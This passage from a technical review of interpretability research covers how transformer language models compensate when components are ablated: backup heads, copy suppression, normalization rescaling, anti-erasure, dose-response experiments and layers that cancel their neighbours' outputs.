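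CE counts both attention and MLP layers, so the 92% figure does not show that attention layers stand in for one another. McGrath and colleagues attribute the figure to the Hydra effect, but they also report that at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers that cancelled less than before. Attention layers played a considerably larger part in the response when early layers were ablated. The 70% figure also combines attention and MLP layers.

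This matters for independence, because an MLP layer that only stops cancelling has not taken over any of the missing work. Cancellation also seems to be common in undisturbed models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers in five of seven open model families tend to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

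The response of the attention layers was fairly concentrated, which may make it easier to add to a circuit diagram. However, an attention layer contains many heads, and the experiment did not establish whether the same heads respond on different prompts. It also did not establish whether layer 20 restores the information that layer 18 normally provides to later layers, or only layer 18's effect on the logit.

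### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time, a less drastic change than ablating a whole attention layer. They did this on The Pile, the large mixed collection of text used to train the Pythia models, which is a broader sample than prompts about facts. They used a million tokens for the Pythia models and two GPT-2 models, and smaller samples for others such as Llama-7B. Because a head usually has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, they averaged self-repair for each head over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest.

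Self-repair appeared across model families and sizes, mainly after ablating heads in the later layers. It therefore does not depend on narrow prompts or on removing many heads at once. Part of it comes from the final normalization factor rather than from other components. The repair was also incomplete, since ablating these heads still produced a small but noticeable drop in the correct token's logit over the full range of text. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to benefit from self-repair.

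The amount of self-repair varies greatly from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted the results for several heads in Pythia-410M on 5,000 individual tokens. Two of these heads showed clear self-repair on average, but on some tokens the rest of the model restored very little, and on others it restored more than the head had contributed, so the prediction improved after the ablation. Another head had large direct effects with no clear relation to how ablating it changed the logit, perhaps because the repair was almost complete.

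Rushing and Nanda picked these heads by hand as illustrations, but their wider results rule out a simple rule such as "later layers restore 70% of any loss". The 70% from the Chinchilla experiment is an average for whole layers on factual prompts. For single heads on general text, a meaningful percentage is hard even to calculate, because many direct effects are close to zero and dividing by them gives extreme values. Researchers could correct for a stable percentage, but they have no such correction for one that changes with the head and the token.

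This variation also weakens Rushing and Nanda's argument that partial repair cannot hide the components that matter most. The argument holds when the differences in importance are large. Suppose head A has a direct effect of 5 and head B has one of 0.3, and later components restore 70% of A's contribution but none of B's. Ablating A then has a net effect of 1.5 and ablating B has one of 0.3, so A still appears more important. But if A's direct effect is only 0.5, ablating it has a net effect of 0.15, and B appears twice as important as A although it contributes less.

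Rushing and Nanda concede that such errors can affect borderline components when the degree of repair differs between heads, and their measurements show that it does differ. They add that the choice of ablation method may also make repair complete or excessive. Ablation would then make a head look useless or even harmful, however much it contributes to the intact model. Researchers can catch some of these cases by also measuring direct effects, but not those in which the head acts mainly through later components.

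### How repair changes with model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, examined whether larger models repair more or less of the same damage. They were interested because developers compress models by deleting parts or storing weights less precisely, and self-repair can hide the resulting damage. They compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. The task was again indirect object identification, and they mainly ablated heads that retrieve the correct name, as the name movers do in GPT-2 small.

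Ten such heads can contribute much more in one model than in another, so Gupta and colleagues compared models at equal damage instead of equal numbers of ablated heads. They measured the damage by the deficit, D, which is the ablated heads' combined direct effect on the margin between the two names. The harm, H, is how much the margin falls at the output, and the repair is D − H. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, the repair in the smallest model was about 0.55, so the margin ended about 0.05 logits larger than before the ablation. In the largest model, the harm was about 0.38 logits.

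They repeated the comparison on 2,000 new prompts with deficits of about 0.8 logits. They also identified the backup heads in each model, the smallest set of heads that supplied 90% of the increases in attention contributions. They measured how much the harm increased when these heads could not respond. The shares in the table follow from their values for deficit and harm.

| Pythia model | Deficit (logits) | Harm (logits) | Share repaired | Backup heads | Extra harm if they cannot respond |
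|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 9 | 0.15 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 14 | 0.38 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 19 | 0.84 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 32 | 0.11 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 34 | 0.30 |

The three smaller models more than made up for the loss, while the three larger ones restored between a third and a half of it. Most of the change occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, so it looks more like a step than a steady decline. The largest model restored less than the smallest partly because it has less suppression to release. The heads that lower the correct name's logit subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact 410-million-parameter model and 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter one.

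The larger models still have backup heads. At 12 billion parameters, preventing the 34 backup heads from responding increased the harm by 0.30 logits, even though the net contribution of all the remaining attention heads, excluding the suppressing ones, had risen by only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads respond in the opposite direction and cancel much of the benefit, but they have not tested this.

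They found a similar trend when they stored the weights of the retrieval heads at four-bit precision instead of ablating the heads. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. However, when they deleted a random half of the eligible heads in each Pythia model, repair showed no consistent trend with size.

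This seems to conflict with Lad and colleagues' finding that models with more layers better withstand having layers deleted or swapped. But one layer out of 48 is a smaller part of a model than one out of 12, so losing it can do less harm even without any repair. Gupta and colleagues kept the damage roughly constant so they could compare the responses.

Larger models tend to repair less of the damage from an ablation, so the measured effect is closer to what the ablated heads were contributing, and ablation may be more reliable in these models. But larger models also tend to have more backup heads, which make a circuit diagram less sparse if they are included. Both conclusions are tentative because they rest on one task and a single trained model of each size. The published error margins cover variation between prompts but not any variation between training runs.

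These studies measured self-repair in models of up to 12 billion parameters, but researchers have tested head removal on a larger one. Lad and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bansal and colleagues in which a 66-billion-parameter model could lose about 70% of its attention heads with little effect on its performance. Like the earlier pruning results, this does not show whether the removed heads were idle or other heads compensated for them.

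Even 66 billion parameters is small by current standards. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, nearly 15 times as many as the largest Pythia model. Companies seldom publish the sizes of their leading models today, so the exact gap is unknown. Because repair dropped sharply between two neighboring sizes in a single model family, there is little basis for predicting how much repair occurs in models many times larger.

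## What makes up the compensating response

The repaired shares in these experiments are net figures. After ablating a head, Rushing and Nanda separate the contributors by adding up the changes in direct effect (DE):

self-repair = Σ ΔDE(later attention heads) + Σ ΔDE(later MLP layers) + ΔDE(normalization)

They measure the first two terms and attribute the remainder to the final normalization. Each measured term can contain several mechanisms, and only some of these conflict with the claim that components keep their roles.

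### Rescaling by the final normalization

The normalization factor comes from a step called LayerNorm or, in some models, a close variant called RMSNorm. It is proportional to the length of the final residual stream vector. Rushing and Nanda found that normalization contributes to self-repair even when every later component keeps its original output. They had expected attention heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair.

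The derivation is simplest for a head with nothing after it except the normalization. Heads in the last layer of a Pythia model meet this condition, because the attention heads and the MLP layer work in parallel. Let r be the final residual stream, u the vector for the correct token, S the normalization factor in the intact model and S′ the factor after the ablation. The original logit is u·r / S. If the ablation changes the stream by h, then

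new logit = u·(r + h) / S′ = (S/S′) × (u·r / S) + (S/S′) × (u·h / S)

The last bracket is the change in the head's direct effect. Subtracting the original logit from both sides gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Without the rescaling, the logit would fall by 0.5, so a 2% rescaling offsets 0.29 of the loss. With a ratio of 1.04, the logit would rise by 0.08 and the head would appear harmful.

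The ratio is usually above 1 because a head that supports the correct token tends to write in a direction that other components also write in, so removing its output reduces the norm of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was greatest. It exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

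Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they warn that this figure shows only that the mechanism exists and is not a precise measurement. The boost depends on the whole logit and hardly at all on the head, so if the head in the example had a direct effect of 0.05, the same 2% rescaling would offset about six times that amount. To keep such values from dominating the average, they used only the top 2% of tokens for each head and limited every percentage to between 0 and 100. They add that the 30% could partly mean that normalization outweighs the head in 30% of cases. Elsewhere they describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

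*Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives a much lower figure. Four models judged statements true or false, and normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked. The two figures are hard to compare because these experiments replaced a neuron's activation with its value on the opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, and measured the gap between the "true" and "false" logits. Rescaling changes a small gap by less than it changes a single large logit. For example, a 2% boost adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only 0.07 to the 3.56 margin in indirect object identification.

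Normalization is therefore not evidence against independence, because no component changes what it does. Researchers can also remove the effect by holding the normalization factor fixed during an ablation. Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally. They now say many other instances of self-repair may also be side effects of putting a model into states it never reaches on real text.

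### Attention that shifts to another token

A second kind of normalization operates inside every attention head. The head gives each available token position a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the positions' value vectors. Because the weights sum to 1, lowering one position's score raises the weights of the others.

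*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) shows how this redistribution of attention weight can hide the importance of a score. Suppose three positions have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and scalar values 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Ablating the first score moves its weight to the second position, and the output is still 1. The first two scores act as an OR gate inside one head, because the output falls to 0 only when both are ablated and the weight moves to the third position.

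Gradients miss it too. When the values are single numbers, the derivative of the output with respect to the score of position j is

sⱼ × (vⱼ − o)

where sⱼ is the position's weight, vⱼ its value and o the head's output. For the first position this is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. Anything that helped to produce the score, such as an earlier head that wrote the information it depends on, will also appear unimportant.

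To see whether this happens in real models, Edin and colleagues looked for cases where several positions contributed substantially to the output in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the effect of ablating the two largest scores together with the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. The joint effect was consistently larger in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a fact-checking dataset, and they report that the pattern is common across the models.

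They estimated these effects from gradients within the head instead of running the rest of the model, so that later components could not compensate. The results therefore do not show how much of the self-repair measured at the output comes from the softmax. The softmax in an ablated head cannot compensate for that head's ablation, because the ablation replaces the output computed from it. Softmax can contribute only in later heads whose attention scores depended on what the ablation removed.

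Edin and colleagues also added a correction for self-repair to an attribution method, which estimates how much each component matters. The corrected method computes gradients as if the attention weights were more evenly spread. Adding this to their other corrections improved the estimates for most models, though less clearly for one Qwen model. They could not establish that the improvement came from correcting for self-repair.

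In the example, both positions were already contributing before the ablation. Edin and colleagues compare them to two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Edin and colleagues hold both soldiers responsible, but they would give no credit to a component that starts contributing only after an ablation. If the nodes of a circuit are whole heads, the shift is invisible and no node has taken over from another. If the nodes are heads at particular positions, the circuit diagram should show two redundant inputs.

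### Neurons that stop erasing

Some later components compensate because they stop offsetting the ablated component's effect. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit, and a later component that reads its output subtracts 0.7, which is called erasure. Ablating the first component removes its contribution of 1 but also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This loss of erasure, called anti-erasure, produces self-repair of 0.7.

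This definition requires the causal link. If a third component drives both the addition and the subtraction, ablating the first component leaves the subtraction in place, and the logit falls by the full 1.

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show why anti-erasure and a takeover look alike in an ablation. Let an input u set a component to x = u, and let the output be y = x + f, where f is the response of a later component. There are two ways to choose f so that setting x to 0 has no effect on y:

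| Case | Later component | Output before ablation | Output after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | f = −x | u − u = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Takeover | f = 0 if x = u, otherwise f = u | u + 0 = u | 0 + u = u |

In both cases x has a direct effect of u and a total effect of zero, so the measured self-repair is the same. But the erasing model never used x to produce its output, whereas the other model did and has a replacement for it. The later component's direct effect before the ablation distinguishes the two, since it is −u in the erasing model and 0 in the other.

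Rushing and Nanda applied this test to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and examined the tokens on which that layer compensated most. The neuron with the largest response usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a weaker negative effect after it, even though the layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct logit. Measuring only whole layers can therefore miss erasure by some of their neurons.

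On any one token, a few neurons can do much of the compensating. Llama-7B's last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, yet on more than 40% of the tokens where an ablated head had contributed most, a single neuron offset 10% of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that a few neurons often added up to most of the layer's net response.

However, the net response is the sum of many smaller changes. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change slightly and that these changes largely cancel out. In one experiment on Pythia-410M, the thousand neurons that contributed most to self-repair accounted for only about half of the total change in the layer, counting increases and decreases alike. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron typically had a negative effect to begin with, so at least some of the others probably compensated by adding support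 rather than through anti-erasure.

The responding neurons also differ from one prompt to the next. For the Pythia-160M head, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each of the tokens with the strongest self-repair. No neuron was among the ten on more than 16% of those tokens. A circuit that included the erasing neurons might be small for one prompt, but it would need many more of them to cover ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the neurons that respond may depend on which token the ablated head was supporting, since other researchers have found suppression neurons that each lower the logits of a group of related tokens.

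### Copy suppression

Attention heads can erase too. *Copy Suppression* explains in unusual detail what head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

The head's weights support this account. For 95.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the head attends to the token more than to any other when given a pure prediction of that token. For 84.7%, the token's logit is among the ten that the head lowers most when it attends to that token.

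The researchers then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, which preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output probabilities. This figure describes one head's effect, not the share of self-repair that copy suppression explains. Only 45% remained when they measured the absolute change in prediction loss instead. Many other late heads scored above 50% on the same kind of test, so a high score is not specific to copy suppression. Still, few components of a language model have a description this well tested on ordinary text.

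In the indirect object identification task, copy suppression produces self-repair because the name movers predict "Mary" and head 10.7 suppresses that prediction. Ablating the name movers leaves less to suppress. To measure this, the researchers recorded how much each later head's contribution to the margin changed after the ablation. If x is a head's contribution beforehand and y its contribution afterwards, its share of the response is

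(y − x) / Σ (y − x)

where the sum covers all later heads. The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, supplied 39% of the response. Since these heads had been opposing the correct answer, that part is mostly a release of suppression. The other 61% came from heads that include the backup name movers, so a majority of the response in this task could still be takeover.

Copy suppression can also lead to a real takeover when the ablated head is itself a suppressor. In the intact model, head 10.7 acts first and weakens the prediction that would otherwise activate head 11.10. Ablating 10.7 leaves the prediction strong, so 11.10 suppresses it more. This interaction could explain up to half of the effect that 10.7 has on prediction loss through later components. Whether a change counts as takeover therefore depends on what was ablated, even when the responding head always follows the same rule.

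The mechanism occurs in more than one head and task. The same researchers found it in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher et al. studied prompts that contradict facts a model has learned. They found that strengthening the heads that favor the learned fact can also suppress correct facts, and concluded that these heads work by suppressing copying in general.

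### Later heads that read the same cue

The backup name movers are the clearest case of one component taking over another's function. *Copy Suppression* contrasts them with the negative heads. When the name movers copy "Mary" in the intact model, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backups attend to it less. Ablating the name movers reverses both changes, so the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backups copy it more.

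This fits Rushing and Nanda's view that the backups respond to a cue that the name movers would normally have removed. Most backups barely changed when *Copy Suppression* removed from the name movers' output only the part that directly raises the logit of "Mary" and let only the queries of the later heads respond. These backups must therefore be controlled by some other part of the name movers' output, which the paper could not identify. Even the negative heads depended only partly on the prediction of "Mary".

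There is good evidence that particular heads take over, but the signal that makes them do so is unknown. Even less is known about the Hydra effect in larger models, and McGrath and colleagues list what the compensating attention heads respond to among their open questions.

If a circuit includes the backups to explain this takeover, it must also include the connection through which the name movers normally suppress them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* goes further, treating the backups' response as the release of a coupling that was already active in the intact model.

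### Possible origins

It is unclear why training would produce backups. Models do not lose attention heads in normal use, so McGrath and colleagues point out that protecting against such a loss seems to waste parameters. The other contributors are easier to explain. Rescaling follows from the arithmetic of normalization, and suppression is useful in the intact model. For example, removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changes GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall.

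The Chinchilla results rule out dropout, the first explanation, as a necessary cause. Dropout may still increase redundancy in models that use it, but testing this would require training otherwise identical models with and without it.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that something similar, which they call "natural dropout", might happen without deliberate dropout. If weight updates occasionally break a component during training, a network that can withstand the loss has an advantage. They also mention an alternative that others have proposed, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

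Rushing and Nanda prefer a third explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and each layer adjusts it to reduce the remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it also writes a signal that the job is done, so a later head does it only if the first has been ablated. Backup heads would then be able to form even if nothing was damaged during training.

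The hypothesis fits the finding that models build up their predictions gradually and stay fairly accurate without their last layer. It also predicts that some heads should do less when their own output is already in their input. To test this, Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads. The direct effect of one GPT-2 medium head fell, and it fell further when they added three or five times the original output. They call such heads self-repressing.

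But other heads were self-reinforcing, meaning their direct effect rose, and some showed a mixture of both. Adding several times a head's normal output may also put the model in a state it never encounters. The drop in the self-repressing head could also come from normalization alone, without any signal that the job is done. The head reads a normalized input, so a large addition shrinks every other signal in it.

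Rushing and Nanda themselves give counterevidence. They point to the apparent lack of repair for previous token and induction heads, and to the S-inhibition heads, which belong to a chain of specialized steps that later layers do not simply repeat. They suggest that some jobs may be so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, while others may be too complex to duplicate. Unless we can identify these jobs in advance, almost any result would fit the hypothesis.

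The evidence from previous token heads is also weaker than it looks. These heads work mainly through later components and have little direct effect on the logit. If another head replaced one of them perfectly, the logit would not change, the direct effect would hardly change, and the self-repair formula would give a value near zero. It would give the same value if the head had been idle. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to check whether the information the head normally passes on still reaches the induction heads after ablation.

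## Graded interventions and observations of the undisturbed model

Most of the evidence for self-repair comes from deleting parts of a network, which may put it into a state that no input would produce. The response of later components might then be an artifact that reveals little about how they work on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda suspected that some self-repair is such an artifact. To test this, researchers have changed components by degrees, observed models without changing them, and damaged the input instead of the network.

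### States that no input produces

How far an ablation departs from normal operation depends partly on the method. McGrath and colleagues note that zero ablation typically takes a network outside its usual range unless its training included some form of layer dropout. Resample ablation uses realistic values, but they come from other prompts, so their combination with the rest of the model's activations may never occur naturally.

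Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the center. They prove that such mixing can produce states outside the natural region for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured such departures in three common intervention methods, but not in head ablation.

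Some departures from natural activations are harmless. If the next step multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, the result does not change. A departure is harmful, or "pernicious", when it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. An apparent backup that responds only through such a pathway would be irrelevant to how the intact model works.

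Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit has the activation

max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP layer, u is a direction, and b is slightly above the largest value of u·x on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all the test prompts and becomes active only if an intervention pushes x further. Two common measures of how far an altered activation lies from natural ones failed to identify the interventions that worked through these pathways. Liu and Chen did better by forcing later neurons back into their natural range and checking how much of the intervention's effect disappeared.

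Liu and Chen then applied this test to the original models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% on one grammar task, but only for a search method they had barred from using the model's main signal. The results suggest that hidden pathways are rarely involved in the models that provide much of the self-repair evidence. However, the test is unreliable when every neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unnatural. The figures also may not hold for ablations, because they come from interventions that switch a model from one answer to another.

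### Ablation as a point on a scale

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* replaces the choice between intact and ablated with a continuous scale. Its main experiments use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact they assert. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, classified each statement as true or false. The researchers measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of words for the correct verdict minus that of words for the wrong one. In each model, they found a core of one or two neurons that accounts for much of this margin. Replacing the core's activation with its activation on the other statement in the pair removed 53–57% of the margin.

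Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner. The midpoint and the contrast are

m = (a + a′) / 2

Δ = a′ − a

Replacing the activation with any value v then amounts to a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

At a dose of 1 the neuron keeps its original activation, and at −1 it takes its partner's activation. At 0 its activation is midway between the two, which favors neither verdict.

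Setting a neuron to zero can be a different intervention on each statement in a pair. Suppose the original activation is 4 and the partner's is −2, so m = 1 and Δ = −6. Zero ablation sets v to 0, which gives a dose of 2(1 − 0) / (−6) = −1/3. This is past the neutral point, so the ablation adds some of the opposite signal. On the partner statement, Δ is 6, so the same ablation has a dose of +1/3 and leaves a third of the signal in place.

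Mean ablation gives an average dose near 0 if the reference set contains as many true statements as false ones. But the formula divides by the contrast, so a pair with a small contrast can receive a large dose, up to 5.1 in these experiments. Resample ablation gives a dose near 1 when the replacement comes from a statement with the same verdict, and near −1 when it comes from one with the opposite verdict. Its effects can therefore vary widely between draws even if every later component follows a fixed rule.

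### Counterweights and relays

To measure a later unit's contribution, E, the researchers held the core at a chosen dose, replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, and recorded how far the margin fell. They compared two runs with the core at the same dose, so the direct effect of changing the core cancels. A positive E means that the unit supports the correct verdict. They propose that

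E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core and γ (gamma) is the strength of the unit's coupling to it. They call a unit with a positive γ a relay, because it passes the core's signal on, and one with a negative γ a counterweight.

For one neuron in Gemma, own is about −0.22 and γ about −0.73 when averaged over true and false statements. The formula then gives these contributions:

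| Dose to the core | Corresponds to | Neuron's contribution (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact model | −0.95 |
| 0 | Neutral midpoint | −0.22 |
| −1/3 | Zero ablation in the invented example | 0.02 |
| −1 | Core has its partner's activation | 0.51 |

The neuron opposes the core's signal in every row. At a dose of −1 the core signals the wrong verdict, so opposing it favors the right one. Anyone who saw only the first and last rows would wrongly conclude that the neuron's role had reversed.

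The researchers chose the units to test from the weights alone, looking for those that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The core could influence 81 of them, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, made up of 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The proportions might differ in a less selective sample. After fitting the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, the researchers tested them at 1/2 and −1/2. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these doses, depending on the model, and the typical error was 9% of a unit's range.

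A straight line would count against a backup that switches on only when the core's signal is gone, since that backup's contribution should stay flat and then rise. But the new doses, 1/2 and −1/2, hardly distinguish a line from a switch. Imagine a pure switch that contributes 0 at every dose from 1 down to 0 and then rises steadily to 1 at a dose of −1. The best line through the three fitted doses (1, 0 and −1) is 1/3 − λ/2, where λ is the dose. It predicts 0.08 at 1/2 and 0.58 at −1/2, while the true values are 0 and 0.5. At these two doses, the line is off by only 8% of the unit's range and explains about 90% of the variance.

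The paper acknowledges that these tests show a smooth response but do not establish that it is linear. Interpolating between neighboring measurements predicted the responses at the new doses better than a straight line did. The quality of the original fits is stronger evidence. The line for the imaginary switch explains only 75% of the variance at the three fitted doses, while the lines for four featured neurons, one per model, explain 94–98%.

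The researchers also tested the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small. They swapped the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 between sentences in which the two names had changed places. Seven of the ten later heads they examined followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The lines fitted to these seven heads explained a median of 97% of the variance. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The response of the other negative name mover, 11.10, was curved but became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled 10.7. This fits the earlier finding that 10.7 normally weakens the prediction to which 11.10 responds.

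Of the eight documented backup heads, four had reliable but shallow slopes, between −0.02 and −0.13. Two, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response. The last two, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot respond because they run in parallel with two of the name movers and before the third. Removing the name movers leaves the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7 unchanged, so any growth in these heads' measured effect must arise elsewhere in the model.

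The swap may also miss the signal that the backups respond to, because it changes only the parts of the name movers' outputs that differ between the two sentences. Most backups respond to a part of the name movers' output that *Copy Suppression* could not identify. If that part indicates only that some name has been copied, it would be the same in both sentences, so a full ablation would remove it but the swap would not, at any dose.

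The law also holds only between the two natural activations. Beyond them the response levels off, and ordinary ablations often fall outside this range. Mean-ablating head 9.6 gave a dose outside it for 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Even within the range, the off-distribution objection partly applies, because the core has an activation from one statement while the rest of the model is processing the other. The main results come from a single task and a single answer position.

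### Layers that reverse their neighbors

Observing an undisturbed model avoids the objection altogether. Patrawala and colleagues ran seven families of open models on about 100,000 tokens of text and compared what successive layers added to the residual stream. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

In the five families that show the reversal (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the average similarity between the contributions of adjacent layers was typically between −0.3 and −0.15, and as low as −0.4. If two contributions are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of the first. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of each model. Layers further apart mostly wrote in unrelated or similar directions.

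Such values are far from what chance would produce. For random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, cosine similarity has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. When Patrawala and colleagues used a stricter baseline that independently sampled each layer's output from that layer's real outputs, a typical case was still about three standard deviations from the average.

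The pattern is also learned. It was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of training, had begun to appear by 21%, and grew stronger as training continued.

To test whether a layer responds directly to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied the earlier layer's contribution by a factor between 0 and 2 before the next layer read it. The next layer opposed the contribution more as the factor increased, and the relationship was roughly linear. At a factor of 0, some layers wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, most strongly near the start of the model. This apparent repair is one end of the same linear trend, which includes the undisturbed model at a factor of 1. Patrawala and colleagues caution that extreme factors create states that never occur in normal use, and that the compensation may come from an unrelated mechanism.

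The reversal is selective. Using a linear approximation of the next layer, they found that this layer almost completely reversed some of the main directions in the previous layer's output and strengthened others by about half. They suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next, with more context, removes those that do not fit. They have not tested this idea directly. If it is right, the correction is a normal step in the computation rather than a safeguard against damage.

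GPT-2 lacks this pattern of layers reversing their neighbors, yet GPT-2 small has the best-documented backup heads, so backup heads do not depend on the pattern. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 also clearly cancels the output of other components, even though the pattern is absent. An average over whole layers can hide the effect of a single head, and it covers every direction in the residual stream, not just those that affect a particular logit.

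### Recovery from damaged inputs

Damaging the input puts the model in states that a real, if unusual, input produces. Garg and Beck (*Spontaneous Context Restoration*, 2026) trained small transformers without MLP layers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted between 10% and 90% of the numbers. With 40% corrupted, a ten-layer model still gave the right answer about half the time, although it had seen only clean sequences in training. After further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, models could tolerate 90% corruption, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean sequences. Training on corrupted sequences therefore helps but is not necessary, much as self-repair can occur without dropout.

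To trace the recovery, they copied activations from a clean run into a corrupted one, position by position. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the intact positions mattered more, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect was at the final position. Garg and Beck found a similar shift in pretrained language models.

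They also ablated four, six or all eight heads in one layer at a time, and accuracy stayed close to normal when averaged over layers. This average could hide a large drop in accuracy at a single layer. The input numbers are also redundant, since 2, 4, _, 8 is enough to infer the rule. The model may therefore succeed by using the remaining numbers, without any component taking over from another. Garg and Beck describe recovery from corrupted inputs as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

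One of their measurements does resemble the dose experiments. They moved the activation at the final position from its clean value towards its corrupted value in quarter steps. A linear prediction of the logit was accurate for the first step. By the last step, its error was about six to eight times as large when the model failed as when it recovered. Recovery is therefore associated with a nearly linear response, but this does not show that linearity causes recovery.

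### Dormant backups or standing couplings

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* concludes that compensation is the release of couplings that are already active in the intact model. This conflicts less than it appears to with the premise of conditional co-ablation, which is that a backup can be dormant until something else is missing.

In the proof by Gong and colleagues, ablating the backup removes (1 − q)w from the logits, where q is 1 with the primary set present and 0 without it. If q could take values in between, the backup's contribution would grow linearly as q fell. The dormant backup would then follow the dose law, with a negative slope that exactly cancels its support in the intact model.

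A neuron in Mistral comes close to this case. Its own term is 0.095 and its slope is −0.093, so it contributes only 0.002 in the intact model but 0.095 when the core is neutral. It would look irrelevant in an ordinary single ablation, but its response fits a line well, which suggests that the core influences it all along.

The disagreement is about backups that respond to the loss of a component's signal only when most of it is gone. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* does not rule these out. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 are candidates because the swap did not affect them, but the swap may not have changed the signal they respond to.

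The two estimates of how much normalization contributes also measure different things:

| | Around 30% | At most 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Rushing and Nanda | *Every Ablation Is a Dose* |
| Text | Ordinary text, on tokens where a head contributes most | 50 pairs of true and false statements in each of three models |
| Intervention | Ablating one head | Moving the core neurons to their partner's activations or beyond |
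| Percentage of | The head's direct effect on one logit | The change in a later neuron's contribution to the verdict margin |

Ablating a head tends to shorten the residual stream, but moving the core neurons sometimes lengthened it. In half of the cases checked, normalization would have shifted the neuron's contribution in the wrong direction to explain its response. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* states that its limit does not apply to deletion, so both estimates could be right.

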